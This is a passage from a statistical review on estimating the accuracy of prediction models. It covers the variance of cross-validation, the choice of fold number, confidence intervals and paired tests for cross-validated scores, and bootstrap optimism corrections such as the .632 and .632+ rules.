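Split noise matters more for a procedure such as one-nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the outcome of the most similar training case. O'Connell and Speiser prove that for this procedure the joint effects of several cases never become negligible, however large the sample. In a simulation with 25 cases and six repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, the split noise left after averaging was 2.8% of the sampling variance, which corresponds to about 17% for a single run. When the procedure predicted the training mean instead, the split noise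 of a single run was under 4%. Repetition is therefore a sensible precaution with small samples and unstable procedures, and the analyst can stop when the average settles. The spread of the repeats indicates only whether the average includes enough shuffles.

### The number of folds

*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) lists three common considerations for choosing K, the number of folds. Using fewer folds makes each fold larger and its score less variable, but it also makes the training sets smaller, which increases the bias. The training sets also overlap more as K grows, which should make the fold scores more correlated. The overlap argument is the reason for the common warning that leave-one-out cross-validation has a high variance.

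O'Connell and Speiser conclude that the warning is generally unjustified. The number of folds doesn't appear in the first-order formula, because every case accounts for the same share of the testing and of the training however many folds there are. Folds covary both because their training sets overlap and because the cases in each fold train the models tested on the other folds. In the Brier-score simulation, the constants imply a covariance of about 0.017/n between the folds when there are only two, even though their training sets have no case in common, and only 0.012/n between any two folds when there are ten.

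The number of folds affects the smaller terms of the variance. Leave-one-out has no split noise, because there is only one way to divide n cases into n folds. Its training sets are also larger, which usually lowers the sampling variance slightly. Leave-one-out has the lowest variance of all K-fold schemes, up to terms that are negligible in large samples, if the sampling variance doesn't rise with the size of the training sets and the joint effects of several cases are small.

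The advantage of using more folds is small. In the simulation with 250 cases, the variance was 1% higher with ten folds than with leave-one-out, 3% higher with five folds, and 19% higher with two. For a procedure of this kind, using five, ten or n folds makes little difference to the variance, but more folds give lower bias. The main reason to use fewer is computing time. If the analyst has time for 50 fits, one run with 50 folds is in theory better than five repetitions with ten folds. This result requires a further condition on how pairs of cases interact, which usually holds but can fail for models that exaggerate risks.

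O'Connell and Speiser also give a case in which leave-one-out has a higher variance than K-fold cross-validation with enough repetitions. A rule predicts the midpoint between the training event rate and 0.75, and the true event rate is between 0.42 and 0.50. The sampling variance then rises with the size of the training sets, which are largest in leave-one-out. They consider such behaviour atypical. The AUC is a more practical exception, since ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares events only with non-events in the same fold, and small folds contain few such pairs.

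### A majority vote with five cases of each class

Leave-one-out is by far the worst choice for the majority vote, a very simple classifier that ignores all features and predicts the class that is more common in the training data. If the classes are tied, it predicts a non-event. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026) analysed this classifier in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, using coin flips as the outcomes, so every possible classifier has a true error of 50%.

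A majority-vote classifier predicts the more common class in its training data. If leave-one-out cross-validation holds out an event from a sample of five events and five non-events, four events and five non-events remain, so the classifier wrongly predicts a non-event. Likewise, it wrongly predicts an event whenever a non-event is held out. All ten predictions are wrong, so the estimated error is 100%, although the true error is 50%. Because the ten fold scores are identical, the spread between folds and the naive standard error are both zero.

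Such a tie occurs in 25% of samples of ten. If the classes are split six to four, removing one case never changes the majority, so the reported error is 40%, the share of the smaller class. More uneven splits give lower errors. The reported error averages exactly 50% over all possible samples, so the estimate is unbiased, but no sample of ten gives an error of 50%.

The failure occurs because the test cases are taken from the same small pool as the training data. Holding out an event leaves one fewer event in the training data, which pushes the vote against the case to be predicted. The effect is weaker with larger folds. Dividing the tied sample into two random folds of five gives an error of 60% in 79% of the possible splits and a higher error in the rest. Five stratified folds, each with one event and one non-event, give an error of exactly 50%, because removing a fold leaves the classes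 balanced.

Nachum and colleagues derive an exact formula for the covariance between folds. For samples of 100 cases, it gives these standard deviations, in percentage points of error.

| How the error is estimated | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 100 new test cases | 5.0 |
| Two folds | 6.4 |
| Ten folds | 7.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 15.0 |

The correlation between two of the 100 single-case folds in leave-one-out is only 0.08. But the variance of a single fold's score, s², is 0.25, so the covariance between two folds, rs², is 0.020, about 90% of the total variance of 0.022. The naive standard error would be about 4.8 points, while the actual standard deviation is about 15. All of this extra variance comes from tied samples, which make up 8% of samples of 100. Their share falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so with 10,000 cases leave-one-out still has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points,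 compared with 0.5 for a test on 10,000 new cases.

In large samples, the mean squared error of the estimate (the average squared distance from the true error) is proportional to √K/n, where K is the number of folds. Two folds give the smallest value, but it is still 1.64 times the mean squared error of an estimate from n new test cases.

The result extends from the majority vote to empirical risk minimisers, which include many classifiers. An empirical risk minimiser chooses, from a set of candidate rules, the one with the fewest training errors. Nachum and colleagues consider a population in which all cases have the same features, some candidates predict one class and some another, and a coin flip between the two decides each case's class. Any empirical risk minimiser then behaves like a majority vote, apart from how it breaks ties. For every empirical risk minimiser, there is therefore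 a population in which the mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation is at least of order √K/n.

### Two results that seem to conflict

The two analyses compare the score with different targets. O'Connell and Speiser study how the score varies around the procedure's average error at the size of the training sets. Nachum and colleagues measure the score's distance from the error of the model fitted to all the data, so their measure also includes the bias from smaller training sets. But in the majority-vote example both targets equal 50%, so the difference in targets can't explain the disagreement.

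The full identity still holds for the majority vote, but the first-order formula that usually simplifies it fails because it assumes that the joint effects of several cases are small compared with the effects of single cases. With leave-one-out on 100 coin flips, an event and a non-event each have a 50% chance of a wrong prediction, averaged over training sets, so the validation influence of every case is zero. The training influence is also zero because all models have the same true error. The first-order formula therefore gives a variance of zero. The entire variance comes from joint effects, which arise when the votes of many cases happen to balance and removing one case decides the vote.

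The lower bound for empirical risk minimisers is also a worst-case result: for every such procedure, the bound holds for at least one population. The population used in the proof has uninformative features and evenly balanced classes. If only 5% of cases were events, the majority vote would predict a non-event in almost every sample of reasonable size, and the number of folds would not affect its error rate.

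Other examples lead to the opposite advice. In their 2025 paper, Nachum and colleagues study a learner that has to find an exact linear function, using arithmetic modulo a prime number. The learner picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data perfectly. Suppose there are 100 unknown coefficients, the prime is 101, and the sample has 110 cases. The full sample almost always determines the function, so the final model makes no errors. In ten-fold cross-validation, each model learns from 99 cases, one too few, and nearly always picks a wrong function with an error of 99%. All ten folds would give roughly that figure. Leave-one-out trains on 109 cases and gets the right answer. The ten-fold estimate is wrong entirely because of the bias from smaller training sets, which the spread between folds can't show.

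They also construct a classifier for which averaging over folds helps little. It switches between predicting only events and predicting only non-events each time the number of training events rises by about √m, where m is the size of a fold. With coin-flip outcomes and at least three large folds, the correlation between folds is about 0.17 however large the shared training set is. The variance of the average score therefore stays above a sixth of the variance from a single fold, even with many folds. This classifier has no practical use, but it proves that no rule for choosing K can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement over a single fold for every procedure.

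Nachum and colleagues conclude that no number of folds is best for all procedures. For a smooth procedure, such as a logistic regression with a fixed set of variables and a reasonable number of cases, the evidence favours at least ten folds, though using more than ten gains little. For a procedure that can switch between very different models when a few cases change, leave-one-out is risky because removing one case at a time can turn a near-tie into a systematic error. Stratified folds of moderate size, repeated a few times, are safer for such a procedure. The spread between the folds does not give the standard error of the score in either case.

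## Which confidence intervals for a cross-validated score hold up?

A confidence interval for a score is a range that should contain the true error in a stated share of samples, usually 95% or 90%. Its coverage is the share of samples in which it does, and its miscoverage is the share in which it misses. The simplest interval, often called naive, treats the n losses from one run of cross-validation as if they were independent:

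score ± z × (standard deviation of the n losses)/√n,

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.64 for a 90% interval. If the loss only records whether the predicted class is wrong, this is the ordinary interval for a proportion. A classifier with an error rate of 20% on 1,000 cases gets 20% ± 2.5 points.

### A nominal 10% that became 31%

Bates and colleagues tested the naive interval on simulated samples of 90 cases with 1,000 independent features, only four of which affected the outcome. The best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. They fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. A 90% interval should miss in 10% of samples, but these intervals missed the fitted model's error in 31%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be √2.65 ≈ 1.6 times as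 wide.

The naive interval leaves out the covariances between losses. These matter most when the data barely determine the model, as with 1,000 features and 90 cases. The interval improves with more data, but in least squares with 20 features, Bates and colleagues found that its coverage was poor until the sample reached about 400 cases.

### The same interval with a different target

Bayle and colleagues proved that, in large samples, this interval covers the K-fold test error at the intended rate. Their version divides by n where the usual standard deviation divides by n − 1. It requires no fits beyond the K in the run, and the proof also applies to leave-one-out cross-validation.

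The proof's stability condition concerns how much the loss on each new case changes when one training case is replaced. Bayle and colleagues first subtract the average change over all new cases, because a shift in the model's overall error moves the target along with the score. The mean square of the remaining changes must shrink faster than σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a case's loss after averaging over training sets. Many procedures satisfy this condition, even one-nearest-neighbour prediction, which fits its training data perfectly.

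They tested the interval on particle-physics and flight-delay data, using 500 training sets at each of several sizes between 700 and 11,000 cases. The models were logistic and ridge regressions, random forests and neural networks, all with settings chosen for stability. The interval covered its target close to 95% of the time and was the narrowest of those compared. Other intervals have guarantees at every sample size, but the narrowest of these that they computed for ridge regression was 91 times wider than the widest of their own.

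These results don't contradict the 31%, because Bates and colleagues used a much smaller sample, where stability may fail, and judged the interval by whether it covered the final model's error. The interval can also be too narrow for the procedure's average error, since it leaves out the variance from training. In the Brier-score simulation with the smoother, a 95% interval of this kind would cover the average error about 85% of the time.

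### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a simple adjustment in 2003 for repeated random splits. The analyst splits the data K times, obtains K scores and computes their standard deviation, S. The ordinary formula for the squared standard error of the mean is S²/K. Nadeau and Bengio replaced it with

SE² = (1/K + n_test/n_train) × S²,

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training cases in each split. For ten splits with 90% of the cases in training, the factor is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 in place of 0.1, which makes the standard error 45% larger. The interval is the mean score plus or minus SE times a quantile of the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, 2.26 for ten splits. If S is 0.05, the 95% interval widens from ±0.036 to ±0.052.

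The added term is based on a guess about the correlation r between the scores of two splits. The variance formulas for correlated folds also hold for splits, and they show that adding r/(1 − r) to 1/K removes the bias exactly. The guess is that r equals the test share of 0.1, which makes the added term 1/9. If the true correlation were 0.2, the corrected standard error would still be about 22% too small. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe the factor as heuristic in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, and no proof shows that the interval has the right coverage for any particular target.

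The correction matters more when the analyst uses more splits. With 100 splits, the ordinary factor falls to 0.01 but the corrected one only to 0.121, so the analyst can't make the interval arbitrarily narrow by adding splits. Without the correction, the interval from repeated splits covered its target far too rarely in every experiment by Bayle and colleagues.

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a method called conservative z, which takes more computation but doesn't require guessing r. The analyst randomly divides the data into two halves and computes a score for each half from repeated splits within it. Because the two scores come from separate cases, they are independent, and half their squared difference estimates the variance of one score. The analyst averages this estimate over several random divisions. The result is usually too large because each half's score uses only n/2 cases, while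 the actual score uses n.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues avoid guessing the correlation by checking cross-validated scores against cases that played no part in them. In each repetition, the analyst

1. divides the data into K folds and sets one aside;
2. runs cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds, which gives an inner score;
3. fits the model to all of those K − 1 folds and computes its average loss on the fold set aside, the outer score;
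4. records a, the squared difference between the inner and outer scores, and b, the variance of the losses in the outer fold divided by the number of cases in it.

After doing this for every fold and for many random divisions, the analyst subtracts the average of b from the average of a.

The difference estimates how far a cross-validated score typically falls from the fitted model's error. Given the K − 1 inner folds, the outer score is an unbiased estimate of the error of the model fitted to them, and its deviation from that error has nothing to do with the inner score. The two deviations therefore add up without a cross term:

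E[(inner − outer)²] = E[(inner − true error)²] + E[(outer − true error)²].

Since a estimates the left side and b estimates the last term, a − b estimates the mean squared error of the inner score. Bates and colleagues multiply this estimate by (K − 1)/K to allow for the larger full sample, then use the square root of the result in place of the standard error in the interval. They also keep the standard error between the naive value and √K times the naive value, and adjust the centre of the interval for the bias from smaller training sets.

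A single fold gives a very noisy result. Suppose the inner score is 25% and the model gets 3 of 10 outer cases wrong. Then a is 0.05² = 0.0025 and b is 0.0233, so the estimated mean squared error, a − b, is negative. Bates and colleagues averaged over 200 random divisions in their experiments. The table shows how often their 90% intervals missed the fitted model's error under misclassification loss.

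| Simulated data | Best possible error | Naive misses | Nested misses | Nested width relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 20 features | 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 100 cases, 20 features | 23% | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| 90 cases, 1,000 features | 22% | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| 200 cases, 1,000 features | 22% | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| 90 cases, 1,000 correlated features | 13% | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |

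The nested intervals' miss rate was much closer to the intended 10%, though slightly too high with 90 cases. These intervals are also wide. With 90 cases and a score of about 42%, the nested 90% interval is roughly ±13 points, compared with ±8.5 for the naive one. Setting aside a fifth of the cases for testing gave even wider intervals, about 2.2 times the naive width, but they still missed in 13% to 20% of samples because Bates and colleagues judged them against the error of a model refitted to all the data.

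Bates and colleagues proved that nested cross-validation's estimate of mean squared error, before rescaling, is unbiased for (K − 1)-fold cross-validation on a sample smaller by one fold. They used simulations to support the coverage of the final interval, but did not prove it.

The number of fits is the main practical obstacle. Each repetition needs a model for every fold left out and for every pair of folds left out, K(K + 1)/2 in all. With 200 repetitions, that makes 3,000 fits for five folds and 11,000 for ten. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, derived a formula that gives the same interval from a single fit. It applies to models whose predictions are a fixed matrix H times the outcomes, such as ridge regression and smoothing splines. For any group of held-out cases, the errors that a refitted model would make are

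(I − H_group)⁻¹ × (residuals of those cases in the full fit),

where H_group is the part of H that belongs to the group and I is the identity matrix. For one held-out case, this just divides its residual by 1 minus its own entry in H. Nested cross-validation needs the errors for single folds and pairs of folds, and the formula supplies both.

The formula saves more computation relative to refitting as the sample grows, if the number of folds grows too. With a fixed number of folds, it requires the same order of computation as refitting, though it can still be faster in practice. It assumes squared error, so it would work for a least-squares fit to outcomes coded 0 and 1, but not for a logistic regression or a random forest.

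### Replacing cases and bootstrapping the procedure

An interval for the procedure's average error has to include the influence of each case on both training and testing. Austern and Zhou proposed measuring that influence directly, in work from 2020. The analyst divides the data into two halves and cross-validates on one of them. A case from the other half then takes the place of one case in the first, and the analyst repeats the whole cross-validation to see how much the score changes. After n/2 such replacements,

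SE² = ¼ × (sum of the squared changes).

Each change is the difference between the influences of two independent cases, so its mean square is twice the variance of one influence. Half the sum of the squared changes therefore estimates the variance of a score from n/2 cases. A score from n cases has half that variance, so the formula divides the sum by four. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues corrected the original formula, which left out one of these halvings, and showed that it gave intervals about 1.4 times too wide.

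Austern and Zhou proved that their method is valid in large samples for the average error of models trained on n − n/K cases. Their stability conditions are stricter than those of Bayle and colleagues, because a change in the model's overall error counts as instability and the joint effect of replacing two cases must also be small. The method needs (n/2 + 2)K model fits, which is 1,260 for 500 cases and five folds.

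Cai and colleagues estimate the same kind of variance by bootstrapping the whole procedure. They draw bootstrap samples, run cross-validation on each one, and measure how much the resulting scores vary. This variation includes split noise, which an exhaustive bootstrap would remove by using very many splits per sample. Cai and colleagues instead use a few splits per sample and subtract the noise with a random-effects model, a standard way of separating variation between groups from variation within them. If each bootstrap sample gets M random splits, then

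sampling variance ≈ (variance of the bootstrap samples' mean scores) − (average variance within a sample)/M.

The method takes 10,000 fits with 500 bootstrap samples and 20 splits of each, but 250,000 with 500 splits of each. The interval is for average performance, so it doesn't account for how far the one fitted model deviates from that average. The analyst must keep all copies of a case on the same side of each split, or the model will be tested on cases it was trained on.

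### A benchmark of thirteen methods

Most of these intervals come from papers that tested them on a few data sets. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 methods on 19 data-generating processes, ten for classification and nine for numerical outcomes. They needed millions of independent cases to know the true errors, and found only one suitable real source, a physics simulation with 11 million cases. They generated data for the other 18 processes, seven with language models fine-tuned to imitate the rows of real tables, three from the covariances of medical data, and eight with existing simulators.

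For each combination they drew 500 samples of 100 to 10,000 cases, but ran the methods that needed the most computation only on the smaller sizes. They estimated each fitted model's true error on 100,000 further cases. They tested all methods with linear or logistic regression, ridge-penalised regression, decision trees and random forests, and tested the best performers with boosted trees, neural networks and a tuned lasso as well. The experiment used more than 135 years of processor time.

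A method passed the first screening if its average coverage was at least 85%, against a target of 95%, and its intervals were no more than eight standard deviations of the score wide. An ideal interval is about half that width. The table lists several of the methods and the number of model fits each would need for 500 cases.

| Interval | Target | Proof of coverage in large samples | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
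| Single split | Error of the model fitted to the training part | Yes | 1 |
| Central limit (Bayle and colleagues), ten folds | K-fold test error | Yes, under stability | 10 |
| Nadeau–Bengio correction, ten splits | None specified | No | 10 |
| Conservative z, ten splits, 12 divisions | None specified | No | 250 |
| Replaced cases (Austern and Zhou), five folds | Average error for smaller training sets | Yes, under stricter stability | 1,260 |
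| Nested cross-validation, five folds, 200 repetitions | Error of the fitted model | No | 3,000 |

On samples of 100 and 500 cases, nested cross-validation and conservative z had very accurate coverage, with intervals only slightly too wide. The central-limit interval and the Nadeau–Bengio correction also passed the screening and took a small fraction of the computation. The leave-one-out version of the central-limit interval did noticeably worse on small samples, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues dropped it. A single split that used 90% of the cases for training also had good coverage, because the test losses are independent once the model is fixed. But its intervals were much wider than the central-limit and Nadeau–Bengio intervals.

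When a single split left only two thirds of the cases for training, coverage fell as the sample grew, at least for trees and forests. These models keep improving with more data, so a model fitted to two thirds of the cases remains worse than the final one. This biases the estimated score, and the bias shrinks more slowly than the interval's width as the sample grows, so the interval misses the final model's score more often.

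On average, each method's intervals covered the fitted model's error about as often as they covered the procedure's average error. In the benchmark, which of the two errors was targeted therefore mattered less than the quality of the variance estimate, although theory suggests that the difference between them can be substantial for flexible models with many features.

No method did well on three of the data sets with numerical outcomes, which had extreme outliers, heavy tails or highly correlated features. Using a loss that capped the largest errors improved coverage on them considerably. Classification avoids the worst of this problem because misclassification and the Brier score can't exceed 1. However, the classification data were mostly balanced, and the larger class made up at most 75% of the cases in the sets with listed class shares. The benchmark also left out the AUC. More evidence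 is therefore needed before applying its favourable results to rare events.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same folds

To find out which of two classifiers is better, an analyst should fit both to the same folds and compute the difference in loss for each case. Suppose classifiers A and B give these results on 1,000 cases.

| | B right | B wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 770 | 30 | 800 |
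| A wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

B's error rate on the 1,000 cases is 3 points lower than A's. The paired difference is 1 for the 60 cases that only A gets wrong, −1 for the 30 that only B gets wrong, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.089, which gives a standard error of 0.94 points and a 95% interval of 3.0 ± 1.9 points. Ignoring the pairing and combining two separate standard errors would give 3.0 ± 3.4 points, which includes zero. The paired interval is narrower because the 140 cases that both classifiers get wrong cancel in the difference.

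Many researchers instead compute one difference per fold and apply the ordinary t-test to the ten differences, even though the test assumes they are independent. If the differences have a correlation of 0.1, the true variance of their mean is 2.1 times the estimate. If they are also normally distributed, the test would wrongly declare a difference between equally good classifiers about 15% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. With 100 random splits and the same correlation, the rate would be about 57%.

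The Nadeau–Bengio correction changes the test in the same way as the interval:

t = (mean difference)/√[(1/K + n_test/n_train) × S²],

where S is now the standard deviation of the K differences. In the example, folds of 100 cases would give an S of about 3 points. The ordinary t-test yields t = 3.2, well above the threshold of 2.26 for ten folds. The corrected test yields 2.2, just below it, so the same data no longer show a significant difference. The correction was designed for random splits, and applying it to folds, as here, adds another approximation.

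Thomas Dietterich's 5×2 test, from 1998, uses five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, so that the two training sets in a repetition have no case in common. Each repetition gives two differences between the classifiers, d_1 and d_2, one from each half. The test statistic is

t = (d_1 from the first repetition)/√[(1/10) × sum of (d_1 − d_2)² over the five repetitions],

and the analyst compares it with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The test needs only ten fits, but its numerator uses a single half of the data and every model trains on only n/2 cases. Researchers have also turned it into an interval for a single classifier, with poor results in the benchmark. For random forests, average coverage started at 90% in small samples and fell sharply as the samples grew, because forests trained on half the data were clearly worse than the final ones. For the other models, it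 settled near 95% only from about 5,000 cases.

Bayle and colleagues compared these tests with their own, which divides the mean paired difference by its central-limit standard error. Their test detected real differences most often, and all the tests wrongly favoured the worse procedure less than 5% of the time. That limit was easy to meet, however, because one procedure in each of these pairs was usually better, so a test would rarely favour the other. When they compared a less regularised neural network with a forest of deeper trees, every test except the one based on a single split had an error rate above 5%.

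### Two classifiers that are nearly the same

The same deeper forests and less regularised networks still had accurate intervals when Bayle and colleagues assessed each one alone. Comparing two models is harder because stability has to be judged relative to the noise. Pairing their scores removes most of that noise, so an instability that is negligible for a single score can dominate the difference between two.

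*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* proves that this can happen with very regular data. It compares two lasso fits whose penalties differ slightly, using normally distributed features and noise, where at least one feature is irrelevant. The relevant quantity is

r = n × (instability of the loss difference)/(variance of the loss difference),

and the central-limit interval requires r to approach zero. For one lasso fit it does. For the difference between the two fits, r grows at least as fast as √n.

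The reason is visible in a simplified lasso that estimates each coefficient by least squares, shrinks it by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. The two fits differ by an amount of order 1/n, so the variance of their loss difference is of order 1/n². The coefficient of an irrelevant feature is often close to the threshold at which it becomes zero. Replacing one training case moves it across that threshold with a probability of order 1/√n, and the difference between the fits then changes by about its own size. The instability is therefore of order 1/n² × 1/√n, and multiplying it by n and dividing by the variance gives √n. Because this ratio grows with n, more data do not make the interval more trustworthy. In simulations, the interval covered the error of a single lasso accurately but contained the true difference far less often than it should have.

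Earlier theorems require the instability, relative to the noise, to shrink faster than 1/n. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* proves that a difference can still be approximately normal if the instability shrinks only as fast as 1/n, provided that replacing a training case mainly affects predictions for similar cases. This condition is plausible for forests and other flexible methods, but it can fail for models with a few coefficients, where every training case shifts every prediction.

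Under these weaker conditions the correlation between folds doesn't vanish, even in large samples, and the interval has to include it. For two folds with equal variances,

SE² = σ²(1 + ρ)/n,

where σ² is the variance of the loss difference and ρ is the correlation between the standardised scores of the two folds. To estimate ρ, the analyst repeatedly trains on a random half of each fold and scores the resulting models on the opposite fold. The scored fold then contains a half that trained the other model and a half that didn't. The analyst takes the difference in total score between these halves, standardises it, and multiplies it by the same difference from the opposite fold. The average of these products over many random halves estimates ρ.

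In simulations, the paper compared forests and neural networks with predicting the training mean, using outcomes that no feature could predict. The 95% intervals that ignored ρ covered the true difference in 85.5% to 92.8% of samples, while those that used an estimate of ρ from 500 repetitions covered it in 94.2% to 95.8%. The 85.5% coverage was for forests fitted to 1,000 cases. Under a normal approximation, it implies a correlation of about 0.8, far above the 0.1 used in the Nadeau–Bengio correction for 90/10 splits. The simulations used only two folds, numerical outcomes and samples of 1,000 or 2,000 cases, so they don't show how well the method works for small classification problems.

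### The best of many classifiers

Choosing the classifier with the lowest cross-validated error makes its score too optimistic, even if each classifier's score is unbiased on its own. The lowest error partly reflects how good the classifier is and partly chance on these particular cases.

Suppose several classifiers all have a true error of 20%, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, about the same as between the losses of A and B above. The winner's expected score is then the expected minimum of these correlated normal variables, which is simple to calculate.

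| Classifiers compared | Winner's expected error, 1,000 cases | Winner's expected error, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 16.6% |
| 100 | 18.3% | 14.5% |

The correlation reduces the problem, because luck that all classifiers share doesn't help any one of them win. With independent scores, the best of 100 classifiers on 100 cases would have an expected error of about 10%. Intervals around the winner's score are also affected. With 100 classifiers and the correlation of 0.7, a 95% interval that would be correct for any single classifier lies entirely below the winner's true error in about a quarter of samples. Different settings of one procedure count as separate classifiers, so tuning a penalty over 100 values carries the same risk, though neighbouring values usually have more strongly correlated scores.

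Bates and colleagues mention two kinds of earlier remedy. Some methods estimate the bias of the winning score and subtract it, and another reports a set of candidates that should include the best one. Such a set can be large. When Cao and Stringer put nested intervals around the error curve of a penalised regression with 100 cases, the curve was so flat that the data could hardly distinguish the smaller penalties from one another.

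The most direct remedy is to treat the choice among candidates as part of the fitting procedure. The analyst sets aside each outer fold in turn, compares all the candidates by cross-validation on the remaining cases, refits the winner to those cases and scores it on the outer fold. With 100 candidates, five outer folds and ten inner ones, this takes 5 × (100 × 10 + 1) = 5,005 fits. Different outer folds may produce different winners, so the score describes the whole process of choosing and fitting. Many authors call this scheme nested cross-validation, a name also used for the method of Bates and colleagues. Unlike theirs, it only removes the selection bias from the score and doesn't estimate the standard error. An analyst who needs both would have to run the whole selection inside every fit of the Bates algorithm.

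## How does the bootstrap estimate performance, and when does it fail?

Analysts use "bootstrap" for two calculations. One keeps the fitted model fixed and resamples the test cases. The other resamples the training cases and repeats the whole fitting procedure on each resample.

### Re-drawing test cases or refitting the model

To bootstrap the test cases, the analyst takes one model's predictions for n test cases, draws n of these cases with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the recomputed scores estimates how much the same model's score would vary across different sets of test cases. For a loss averaged over cases, it almost equals the ordinary standard error. The method is more useful for scores whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the difference between two AUCs. It doesn't measure how much the model would change with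 another training sample. It also doesn't correct for optimism, so if the analyst applies it to the training cases, the recomputed scores vary around the training score, which is too good.

Refitting the procedure on bootstrap samples produces models that differ roughly as models from other training samples would, so it also captures variation from training.

As with cross-validation, the variation a confidence interval should include depends on whether its target is the fitted model's performance or the average performance of the procedure that produced the model. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) derives this for large samples. An optimism-corrected score differs from the fitted model's performance mainly because of chance in the cases used to evaluate the model, since the score and its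 target involve the same model. The score differs from the procedure's average performance because of chance in both training and evaluation.

Each refit must repeat every step of model building. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) lists this among its standards for internal validation. *Diagnostic value of bronchoalveolar lavage fluid cytokine and lymphocyte profiles*, a study of lung infections in lymphoma patients, repeated the imputation, variable selection and regression in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. *Predicting clinically actionable metagenomic next-generation sequencing in sepsis through dynamic inflammatory trajectories* also used 1,000 samples, drawn from 72 patients, but refitted only the final models with the predictors already chosen. Its corrected AUC therefore does not account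 for the optimism from choosing those predictors, as the study acknowledges by calling its estimates conditional.

### Four estimates from the same refits

The out-of-bag estimate uses each refitted model only on cases that its bootstrap sample left out. The analyst

1. draws B bootstrap samples and repeats the fitting procedure on each;
2. averages the loss of each case i over the models fitted without it, which gives E_i;
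3. averages E_1 to E_n, which gives the out-of-bag error.

With 200 bootstrap samples, each case is used to test about 74 models. The estimate is usually pessimistic because each model is trained on only about 63% of the distinct cases. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) note in *Improvements on Cross-Validation* that the estimate agrees closely with cross-validation that trains on half the cases.

The .632 rule mixes this error with the training error, which is too low:

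.632 error = 0.368 × training error + 0.632 × out-of-bag error.

The weights come from a rough argument about distance. A model makes more errors on cases further from its training data, and the training cases themselves are at distance zero. A bootstrap sample has fewer distinct cases than the full sample, so out-of-bag cases lie about 1/0.632 times as far from it as new cases lie from the full sample. If the error rises linearly with distance, the true error is 63.2% of the way from the training error to the out-of-bag error.

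A model that memorises its training cases breaks the straight line, since its error is zero at distance zero and jumps immediately beyond it. Efron and Tibshirani designed the .632+ rule for such models. It first estimates the no-information error, γ, which the model would have if features and outcomes were unrelated. If p is the share of events and q is the share of cases that the model classifies as events, then

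γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The rule then measures how far overfitting has gone and shifts the weight accordingly:

R = (out-of-bag error − training error)/(γ − training error),

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R),

.632+ error = (1 − w) × training error + w × out-of-bag error.

The result equals the .632 error when there is no overfitting (R = 0) and the out-of-bag error when overfitting is complete (R = 1). In small samples, the rule caps the out-of-bag error at γ and keeps R between 0 and 1. The same formulas work for the AUC, with 0.5 as the no-information value.

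Most clinical prediction studies that validate their models by bootstrap use a fourth method, the optimism correction associated with the biostatistician Frank Harrell. Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, describe its steps. The analyst scores each refitted model twice, on its own bootstrap sample and on the full original sample. The first score minus the second is that refit's optimism, and

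corrected score = training score − average optimism over the B refits.

The bootstrap sample stands in for the training data, and the original sample stands in for the population. But the original sample includes every case in the bootstrap sample, so on average 63% of the test cases were also used to refit the model.

### A classifier that memorises random labels

Suppose an analyst randomly labels half of a large sample of distinct cases as events and the other half as non-events, then fits a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the class of the most similar training case. The labels are random, so no classifier can do better than 50% accuracy on new cases, but this one is always right on the training data because each case is its own nearest neighbour.

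A refitted model correctly classifies all the cases in its bootstrap sample and half of the others. Its accuracy on the original sample is therefore 0.632 × 100% + 0.368 × 50% = 81.6%. Its accuracy on its own bootstrap sample is 100%, so the estimated optimism is 18.4 points, although the true optimism is 50 points.

| Estimate | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | each case finds itself | 100% |
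| Optimism correction | 100% − 18.4% | 82% |
| .632 rule | 0.368 × 100% + 0.632 × 50% | 68% |
| Out-of-bag | only cases the model hasn't seen | 50% |
| .632+ rule | R = 1, so w = 1 | 50% |

More bootstrap samples wouldn't change these values, since the bias comes from the overlap between training and test cases.

Efron and Tibshirani simulated this situation with 14 and 20 cases. The average estimated accuracies were, respectively, 83% and 82% for optimism correction, 69% and 68% for the .632 rule, 59% and 56% for the .632+ rule, and 51% and 49% for the out-of-bag estimate. The .632+ rule was still too optimistic in these tiny samples because it lowers the out-of-bag error to γ when it exceeds γ by chance, but makes no matching adjustment when the error is too low by chance.

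When the features are informative, optimism correction also gives 36.8% of the out-of-bag error for any classifier that fits its training cases perfectly, and the .632 rule gives 63.2% of it. In another of the simulations with 14 cases, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a true error of 29%. Optimism correction gave 11%, the .632 rule 19%, the .632+ rule 26% and the out-of-bag estimate 30%. Forests of fully grown trees and large neural networks can also come close to fitting their training data perfectly, so an analyst should not use optimism correction or the .632 rule for them.

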